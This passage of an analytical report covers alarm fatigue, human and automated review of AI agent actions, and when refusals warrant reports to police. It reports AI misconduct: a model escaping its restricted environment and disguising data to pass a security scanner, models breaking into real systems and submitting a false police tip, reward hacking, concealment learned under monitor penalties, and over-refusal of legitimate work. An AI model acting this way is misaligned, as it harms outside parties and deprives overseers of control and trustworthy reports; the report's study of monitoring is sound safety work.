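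In intensive care, the estimated response time rose from 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 unneeded alarms to 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes, and the increase came from the slowest responses. After 80 or more unneeded alarms, the ward nurses answered half of the next alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30, but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes instead of 18. The nurses seem to have kept answering some alarms promptly while leaving others for much longer, which fits discounting or overload better than a general loss of attention.

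The study was too small to adjust for workload. Patients whose monitors sound constantly may also need more care, so their nurses may have been slower because they were busier.

A later study at the same hospital filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average response time of seven minutes overall, but under one minute for alarms that needed action. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4. These nurses were still noticing alarms and were good at predicting which ones mattered, probably from the type of alarm and what they knew about the patient.

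The same study offers some support for the other explanations. Nurses with only one patient responded faster, which is consistent with overload. Response times grew by about 15% with each hour of a shift, which suggests tiredness. Nurses with less than a year's experience were also faster, perhaps because they had not yet learned to discount alarms.

The evidence that more alarms cause more fatigue is weaker than the attention to the subject suggests. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established how closely alarm numbers and fatigue are related, and do not agree on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly different fatigue from those who worked fewer, but a survey of that size could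 miss a moderate difference.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

A related problem is that people searching pictures are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

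The effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in ordinary work than in that session, up to 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

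Lapses of attention are not the main explanation. In older vigilance experiments, people watched for a signal that soon disappeared, so a moment's distraction was enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A stored conversation would also stay available for as long as the reviewer was reading it.

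*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from everything else did not reliably change, but people wanted much more evidence before they reported a target. The average shift in the evidence they wanted was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. It may be somewhat exaggerated, because small studies reported the biggest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

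Requiring more evidence for a rare event follows from Bayes' rule and usually reduces false alarms. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a cancer or an attack.

Telling people after every picture whether they had been right made the shift larger, presumably because it kept reminding them that targets were rare. In some tasks without feedback, the opposite happens. When people sort ambiguous items and one category becomes rare, they can begin to put more borderline items into it. An AI company's reviewers sort ambiguous conversations and seldom learn what the user went on to do, so as real threats become rarer, they might become too ready to see a threat in a novelist's questions.

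Layman and Roden's own experiment is closer to alert review. They recruited 52 volunteers at an American university, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists, and analysed results from 51. Each volunteer judged 50 alarms, each for an account that had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The volunteers received no feedback on whether their answers were correct.

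The second group took 40% longer (a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4). Its median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 33%, against 80% for the first group. Both groups judged about three-quarters of their alarms correctly, and most of the drop in precision follows from the mix of alarms. Someone who escalates 75% of real alarms and 25% of false ones has a precision of 75% when half the alarms are real and 33% when 7 in 50 are.

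The two groups did not differ significantly in how many real alarms they caught. The group with fewer false alarms had a lower median (83% versus 86%) but a higher average (78% versus 69%). The experiment could easily have missed a real decline, because each group had only about 25 people and each person in the group with more false alarms saw only seven real ones. It also lasted less than an hour. Layman and Roden cite a study of phishing emails that did find more misses, but 99% of the messages in that study were harmless, a much more extreme mix than in this experiment.

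Some people who work with alerts doubt that false ones do much harm. In Roden, Layman and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), Roden suggests, partly from personal experience, that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms because these teach them what normal activity looks like. This is plausible where harmless alerts resemble each other and attacks look different, but less so when people ask an AI system about poisons, since a novelist and a poisoner may use the same words.

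### Approving an AI agent's commands

Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code normally asked its user's permission before it ran a command. Each request was in effect an alert, and nearly all of them were for harmless commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people reviewed these requests, using 1,053 professional testers hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic check, in which a separate model judges each command, stopped 937 of them (89%).

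The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through. Having a person review those commands would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like alarm fatigue, but it explains few of the misses. Even if testers had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands and approved the other 874.

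The setting may explain part of it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, although they did not know what the study measured. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would stop a command that could damage their own work.

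The stakes were equally low throughout, so they cannot easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who approved everything without reading may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, so the fall may partly reflect which testers were left.

Some evidence comes from people's own projects. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the results supported a change that Anthropic was announcing to its customers. Even so, the difference was in the same direction as in the experiment.

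Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. This doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which suggests that the same people engage with some decisions and approve others with little thought. The 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because a plan contains choices users have opinions about, and rejecting one is an ordinary way to steer the work.

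Anthropic found that 62% of users had also turned off some of the requests, either by using a mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Hospital staff sometimes silence or disable monitors for similar reasons. In both cases, people deliberately stop interruptions they don't think are worth having, rather than failing to pay attention.

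The automatic check did equally well in short and long sessions, so it is a good remedy for reviewers' tiredness. But Anthropic has acknowledged that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who really reviews every action.

### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Reviewers can also dismiss a correct alert as false. AI models learn partly by practising in training environments, which set tasks and reward success. If an environment is flawed, a model may earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

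The mistake could matter a great deal, because Anthropic believes that such flaws contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour in its models. When it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the resulting model would take harmful actions in simulations to score well.

Someone had looked at these flags and made a decision, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Overload is more plausible, because by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each flag. Reviewers may also have discounted the flags because too many earlier ones had been wrong. Anthropic now wants to improve the monitors' precision, which suggests that false flags were a problem. It has not published how many flags reviewers dismissed, or how many of those dismissals were mistaken.

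Real flaws were not especially rare, either. When Anthropic stopped changes to its environments for about a month in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use and then had to fix them. So the low-prevalence effect is less likely to be the main cause here than it would be for refused requests.

Anthropic is also tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should help if reviewers were too quick to assume a false positive. But if they were overloaded, stricter criteria could make the backlog worse, because each decision would take longer.

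### Which remedies have worked?

Hospitals have reduced alarms more easily for individual patients than for whole wards. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, paired eight wards of a children's hospital and tossed a coin to choose one ward from each pair. On the chosen wards, staff used a daily meeting to discuss the patients with the most alarms and agree on changes to their monitors.

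Alarms on the chosen wards did not fall significantly compared with the others, because staff discussed fewer than one patient per ward per day, too few to affect the total. Alarms for the patients they did discuss fell by 97 a day more than alarms for patients they did not, and the researchers linked no emergencies to the changes. The trial counted only alarms, so it doesn't show whether nurses responded any faster to those that remained.

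Other results are mixed:

- *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* includes a study in which staff adjusted the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43% without compromising safety.
- Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and standard training did not do enough to improve alarm fatigue in one intensive care unit.
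- In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the false share of alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9% after nurses attended workshops. But the number of true alarms nearly doubled, from about 141 to 262, so part of the change may have come from differences between the patients.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Attempts to make people search more carefully have mostly disappointed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at. Filming people improved their searches in general but did not remove the effect. Studies disagree about whether having a second person check helps.

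Planting known targets works better. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 81 students searched pictures for two different letters, and the researchers added pictures that always contained one of them. The students found 74.4% of the real targets with the planted ones present and 68.7% without. For the letter that appeared in most of the planted pictures, the detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The planted targets seem to have helped mainly by making people think that kind of target was more common, so they looked for it.

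Airports project fake images of weapons into scans of real bags, partly to measure how well each screener performs. An AI company could similarly mix invented conversations involving misuse into the real ones its reviewers check. It would have to vary them, or reviewers would get better at finding only the kinds of misuse it planted.

### Adding refusals to a review queue

If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, about 1 refused request in 900 would be harmful at the best likelihood ratio from the protein test. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each refusal would see a harmful one about every nine working days. In most laboratory studies of rare targets, the targets made up 2% to 5% of cases. People already miss many targets at those rates, and harmful requests would be even rarer among refusals.

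Mixing refusals with more accurate alerts could even reduce the amount of misuse that reviewers find. Suppose a team reads 1,000 classifier flags a day, of which 450 are correct, and misses 10% of the harmful cases, so it finds 405. The company then adds 9,000 refused requests a day, about 10 of which are harmful. The work grows from about 10 eight-hour shifts a day to 104, and the harmful share of the queue drops from 45% to under 5%.

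| Share of harmful cases that reviewers miss | Harmful cases found in the combined queue |
|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 414 |
| 12% | 405 |
| 20% | 368 |
| 30% | 322 |

In laboratory searches, making targets rare has raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or more. Reading conversations is a different task, and the effect may be smaller when reviewers get no feedback, but a rise of only two percentage points in the team's miss rate would cancel out the ten extra cases gained from the refusals.

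A separate queue for refusals would keep them from diluting the classifier's flags. It would do little to help reviewers notice harmful requests among the refusals, because almost all the requests they saw would still be innocent. To raise the harmful share of that queue to 10%, the company would have to add about 110 invented harmful cases to every 1,000 refusals. Even when targets appear in 10% of cases, people in laboratory searches can miss 40% of them.

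These numbers add to the case for storing refusals and showing them only to a reviewer who already has another reason to look at the account. A company that wants people to review some refusals directly should start with a small number, chosen for something more specific than the refusal itself, and test the reviewers with planted cases, both harmful and innocent. The innocent cases are needed because reviewers who rarely see a real threat may start to see threats that aren't there.

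## When do blocked actions show that a model is misbehaving?

A single blocked command is weak evidence that a model is misbehaving. Claude Code's automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but it also stops some harmless ones, and an agent can propose a dangerous command by mistake. The agent's behaviour after the block is usually better evidence.

### How auto mode judges an action

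In auto mode, a separate language model, called a classifier, checks some of Claude's actions before they run. Anthropic designed the setting so that most actions skip this check. Claude can freely read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier, which decides whether to allow them.

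The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact actions Claude proposes. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations, because a persuasive but false one ("the user already approved this") could lead the classifier to allow something dangerous. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. As a result, if Claude proposes to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the job up or invented it. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

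The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to flag an action, and it errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same information step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to send private data outside.

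| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions, or about 9 of 52. With a sample this small, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

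The classifier has since improved. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for attacks that got past it, and then gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were synthetic and deliberately malicious, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

With the original error rates, the classifier is about 200 times as likely to block an overeager action as a harmless one (83% against 0.4%). About 17% of blocks would be correct if 1 in 1,000 checked actions were overeager, and about 2% if 1 in 10,000 were. Anthropic has not published the real proportion of overeager actions.

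Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block. False blocks alone could produce that figure, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a harmless session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might propose something dangerous:

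- The agent is overeager. It understands the goal but takes a step the user would not approve, such as using a password it happened to find.
- It makes an honest mistake, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy.
- An attacker has planted instructions in something the agent read.
- The model is misaligned, which in the standard case means that it pursues a goal of its own.

The classifier blocks an action whatever its cause and never receives Claude's explanations, so the record of the block seldom shows why Claude tried the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Claude may have been overeager or mistaken, and an investigator would need the rest of the session to find out which.

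The likelihood of each cause also depends on the model. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. If an agent often follows planted instructions, a dangerous action is weaker evidence of a fault in its own aims.

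After saying that it had not seen the fourth cause in practice, Anthropic investigated several cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The results do not fit the list of causes well. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the models had pursued only the task they were given, but it still called their behaviour misaligned because they were willing to cause harm to finish the task and tended to explain away evidence that the harm was real. A company that looks only for models with secret goals could miss a model like this, because the model's blocked actions would look like ordinary overeagerness.

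### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops and returns control to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends.

Suppose a session contains 1,000 checked actions, all harmless, and each independently has a 0.4% chance of being blocked. On average, four will be blocked. The chance that three particular actions in a row are all blocked is 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. Such a run could start at 998 places, so the chance of one somewhere in the session is about 1 in 16,000. The chance of reaching twenty blocks is roughly 1 in 100 million. On these assumptions, a rule that interrupts a session after three blocks in a row or twenty in total would hardly ever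 interrupt harmless work of this length.

In practice, false blocks probably cluster. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted. If a company has not added its own servers to the trusted list, the classifier may block several uploads to them in a row. The table keeps the average at four false blocks per session and changes only how likely one false block is to follow another.

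| Chance that a false block is followed by another | Chance of three in a row in 1,000 harmless actions |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent) | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 39% |

Three blocks in a row are strong evidence of misbehaviour only if one false block doesn't make another much more likely. Anthropic could check this by counting how often one false block follows another in sessions it has reviewed. Telling Claude to try something safer after a block should make repeated blocks less common, but only if the new approach doesn't trigger the same rule.

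Another weakness of the limit of twenty is that false blocks add up over a long session. A harmless session with 5,000 checked actions would have twenty false blocks on average, so about half of such sessions would reach the limit. For agents that work for days, the share of actions blocked would be a fairer measure than the total, as it is for heavy chatbot users.

The rule can also trigger too late. If an agent proposes three dangerous actions and the classifier independently misses 17% of them, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through. The chance would be lower if the three actions were nearly identical, because the classifier would probably judge them alike. The person who then takes over may not be reliable either, since the professional testers stopped so few dangerous commands.

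Even so, returning control to the user is a sensible response to such uncertain evidence. The user can often see at once that the agent was uploading to the company's own server, and a mistaken interruption does little harm. But the same three blocks would be a poor reason to report the model as dangerous.

### What the agent does next

In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, proposed publishing it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. In another case, Claude was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training runs in progress. Anthropic says that after the block in each case it describes, Claude either found a safer approach or checked with the user.

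These cases began with alarming proposals but ended reassuringly. The agent was careless about how it reached its goal, but it accepted the limit when it was blocked. If it had then split the report into pieces to get it past the check, the first block would have looked much more serious.

Trying again after a block is not suspicious in itself, since Claude is instructed in auto mode to look for a safer way. A reviewer needs to know whether the new attempt avoids the danger or only avoids the check. Saving the report to a different internal folder would avoid the danger, but disguising it and sending it to the same public site would not.

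OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that looked for ways around its limits. OpenAI had built it to work alone for very long periods and was using it internally. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the user told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked for them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub.

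In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other AI systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the material the scanner was looking for. It said, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

If an agent disguises a blocked action and gets it past the scanner, a log of blocked actions might contain only the first attempt. A rule that escalates after three blocks in a row would not be triggered. When the blocks stop, the agent may have accepted the limit or found a way around it, so a reviewer has to read the actions that followed, including the permitted ones.

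Stopping once is also weak evidence that a model reliably respects a limit. During one of Anthropic's hacking exercises, an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems and stopped as soon as it identified them as real. Anthropic then restarted the model many times from earlier points in the same session, and in most of these reruns it continued the attack. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. A company therefore has to repeat the situation to test whether a model reliably stops, as it would to test whether a chatbot reliably refuses a prompt.

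An agent may also persist after a block partly because its task has no permitted way to finish or give up. In another of the exercises, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each hacking challenge can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one doesn't work.

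### Harm that no safeguard blocked

Records of blocked actions omit cases where the safeguard failed or didn't exist. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, Claude submitted a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later.

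Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such events into four kinds: Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. The police tip may have had a simpler cause, because an agent told to carry out tasks on random pages will eventually reach one where it should do nothing.

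Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing stored transcripts, starting in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of sessions affected. Readers therefore can't tell whether the behaviour is common. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools catch such actions reliably. The tools blocked every case in the report, but new cases are harder to catch.

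Anthropic also found the more serious break-ins by searching stored transcripts. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

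*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a much higher rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This rate isn't directly comparable with the one from the larger search, which covered many tasks unrelated to hacking and for which Anthropic reported only the absence of other severe cases. Still, the difference is a reason not to quote a single base rate for misbehaviour by AI agents. A block during a hacking exercise with a live internet connection deserves more suspicion than the same block during routine programming.

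In all these exercises, the testers had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. A count of blocked actions would therefore have missed some of the worst behaviour Anthropic has reported. Anthropic found one incident seven months later from the stored transcripts.

### Monitors that alert a person

A monitor that looks at whole sessions can raise few enough alerts for one person to read. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its internal monitoring had raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, and none at the highest level, over five months and tens of millions of coding sessions. That is about seven alerts a day, or at most about 1 session in 10,000.

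The absence of top-level alerts was a good sign about the models OpenAI was using at the time, as far as the monitor could detect, but it did not predict how later models would behave. Months later, OpenAI began using the long-running model that got out of its restricted environment, and the company's existing tests had not captured that model's failures. A company can't safely assume that a low alert rate for one model will hold for another, particularly when the new model is more persistent.

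After those failures, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that follows the whole session as it runs and can pause the work for the user to check. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

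In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a stricter response for its own tests of unreleased models. A classifier checks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to break out of the test environment or probe it aggressively. It blocks the action before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a person the first time this happens, instead of allowing three attempts.

The stricter rule makes sense in that setting. Anthropic loses only a test run if the alarm is false, while a single successful escape could harm people outside. The behaviour is also more specific than the actions auto mode blocks. Some escape attempts are still innocent, because Anthropic recommends asking a model to try to escape, under close supervision, before a test begins. Anyone who receives an alert would need to know whether such a trial was under way.

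Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three break-ins it had studied in depth. Its new live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and auto mode would have stopped two of the three. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the worst break-in, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true.

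That result supports Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's explanations from the auto mode classifier. But a model's reasoning can also reveal a plan before any single action looks dangerous, as it did when OpenAI's model wrote that it was trying to get past a scanner. A company that uses one monitor for actions and another for reasoning can catch some cases that either would miss alone, as long as it doesn't dismiss an alarm about an action because the model's explanation is reassuring.

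### Training a model against its alerts

If developers train a model by lowering its reward whenever a monitor raises an alert, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 practice sessions and a monitor catches 830 of them. If the company penalises those 830, training makes that behaviour less common. The other 170 still earn full reward, so training also reinforces whatever those sessions had in common, which may be that the misbehaviour was hard to see. The number of alerts falls whether the model has become safer or better at hiding misbehaviour, so the company can't tell from the alerts alone which has happened.

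Anthropic has seen related problems. In February 2026, it undid three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. Among other faults, the model had been exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It tries to avoid this because a model rewarded or penalised for its written reasoning could learn to hide its real reasoning. In simulations, the model that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments where it could cheat repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat.

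These cases show that models learn to satisfy a measure without doing what its designers wanted, and that strong enough pressure to score well can lead them to evade monitors. None of the cases shows how often penalising alerts leads models to conceal misbehaviour. The danger is greatest when the same alerts are used both to train the model and to judge whether the training worked.

When Anthropic installed a version of its August classifier in training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving models a reason to evade it, but has not explained how. Even ending a task after an alert could act as a penalty, because the model loses its chance to earn the reward.

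A company can still learn from alerts. It can find and remove whatever rewarded the misbehaviour, as Anthropic does when it repairs an environment that rewards cheating. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. Training them to remember better made them behave as intended for longer, which addressed a cause of the alerts without teaching the models to avoid the monitor. OpenAI also turned its incidents into new tests, and found that models which improved on them behaved more safely in real use.

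Keeping a second monitor out of training would add some protection. If alerts from the first monitor fell while alerts from the second stayed level, the company would have reason to suspect that the model was hiding misbehavior. The comparison would work only if the two monitors detected different signs, since a model that learned to evade one might otherwise evade both.

### When a model refuses legitimate work

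An agent can also go wrong by declining work it should do. Most such refusals probably come from excessive caution, as when a model refuses to answer an ordinary biology question. They waste the user's time, but the user knows about them and can rephrase the request or use another model.

A pattern of refusals could be a sign that a model is misbehaving. Suppose a model refuses 1% of ordinary programming tasks but 10% of tasks that involve building monitors for AI agents. It might be avoiding work that would restrict AI systems, or it might be reacting to words such as "attack" and "evade", which are common in that work. The company could test this by using the same words to ask the model for monitors of ordinary software. If the model refused 10% of those requests too, the words would be the more likely cause.

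Open refusal is also one of the less dangerous ways for a model to resist instructions. Anthropic has published test cases in which models acted against a user's wishes for motives of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Some altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript. A log of refusals would contain none of this, because the models appeared to be doing the work.

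A company that treated every refusal of legitimate work as misbehaviour, and penalised it in training, could make this problem worse. The model might learn to do the work, or it might learn to accept the task and do it badly without saying so. Companies therefore have good reason to let a model refuse openly, to record its refusals, and to check separately whether it properly does the tasks it accepts.

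## When should a refused request be reported to the police or another authority?

A refused request alone rarely justifies a report to the police. At the best ratio from the protein test, only about 1 refused request in 900 would be harmful, and some of the harmful ones would come from people who were never going to attack anyone. A company needs other evidence, such as a target, a weapon or a plan, and has to decide how much to wait for. Many people believe OpenAI waited for too much before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

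### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. It flagged the conversations several times that month, according to Owen and Hayes in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. After human review, about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and some urged the company's leaders to do so, according to The Standard, citing the Wall Street Journal. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the leaders decided the account did not meet OpenAI's threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. The company banned the account.

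Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning users missed. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and brother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It found the second account only after her name became public, and gave the police that information too.

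O'Leary set out the company's new criteria in the letter to the Canadian minister 16 days later. OpenAI can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the automated systems flag violence.

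Some of these changes had begun "several months" before the letter, so they may predate the attack. If they do, OpenAI may already have had a closed case that it would have reported to the police under its newer criteria. It could have found such cases by applying the new criteria to old bans, but O'Leary does not say whether anyone tried this.

### Had ChatGPT refused anything?

The text of OpenAI's request to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits became public on December 7, 2026. In it, the company says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). As the defendant, OpenAI has a reason to stress refusals. Press accounts of the filing do not give the total number of prompts or the number of refusals before the June 2025 ban.

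No public evidence shows that a refusal caused the original flag. A classifier can flag a conversation even when the chatbot answers, and ChatGPT seems to have answered many of Van Rootselaar's requests. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones articles, one of which relied on unnamed sources. The articles describe ChatGPT advising Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and suggesting improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

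A count of 1,800 refusals would have been a good reason to have a reviewer look at the account. The Beam report measured a 2.3% refusal rate on everyday prompts, and at that rate an ordinary user would have to send about 78,000 prompts to be refused that often. But someone who writes violent fiction every day might also reach that count, so the count alone would be a poor reason to call the police.

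An alert based on refusals would have changed little for the first account, because reviewers were already looking at it. But if several hundred of the refusals happened on the second account, a rule about repeated refusals could have brought it to a reviewer, who might then have connected it with the ban.

Such a rule would have had to work quickly. OpenAI says that after several cautious replies, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer version of ChatGPT and would use another AI model. Her use then fell by more than 90%, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT presumably refused fewer of her requests as a result, but there was no sign that she had become less dangerous.

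Better evidence may follow. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep secret the conversations quoted in the lawsuits, apart from narrow redactions, but the parties must still negotiate over the complete logs. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

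### What one known miss can tell us

OpenAI's old threshold missed someone who went on to kill. But we don't know how many harmless people would have been reported to the police under a lower threshold, because OpenAI has not published how many accounts looked similar in June 2025. Reporting all of them would have meant 19 needless investigations if there were 20 such accounts, and 19,999 if there were 20,000. The attack would look equally preventable in either case, because people looking back see only the shooter's account and already know about the attack.

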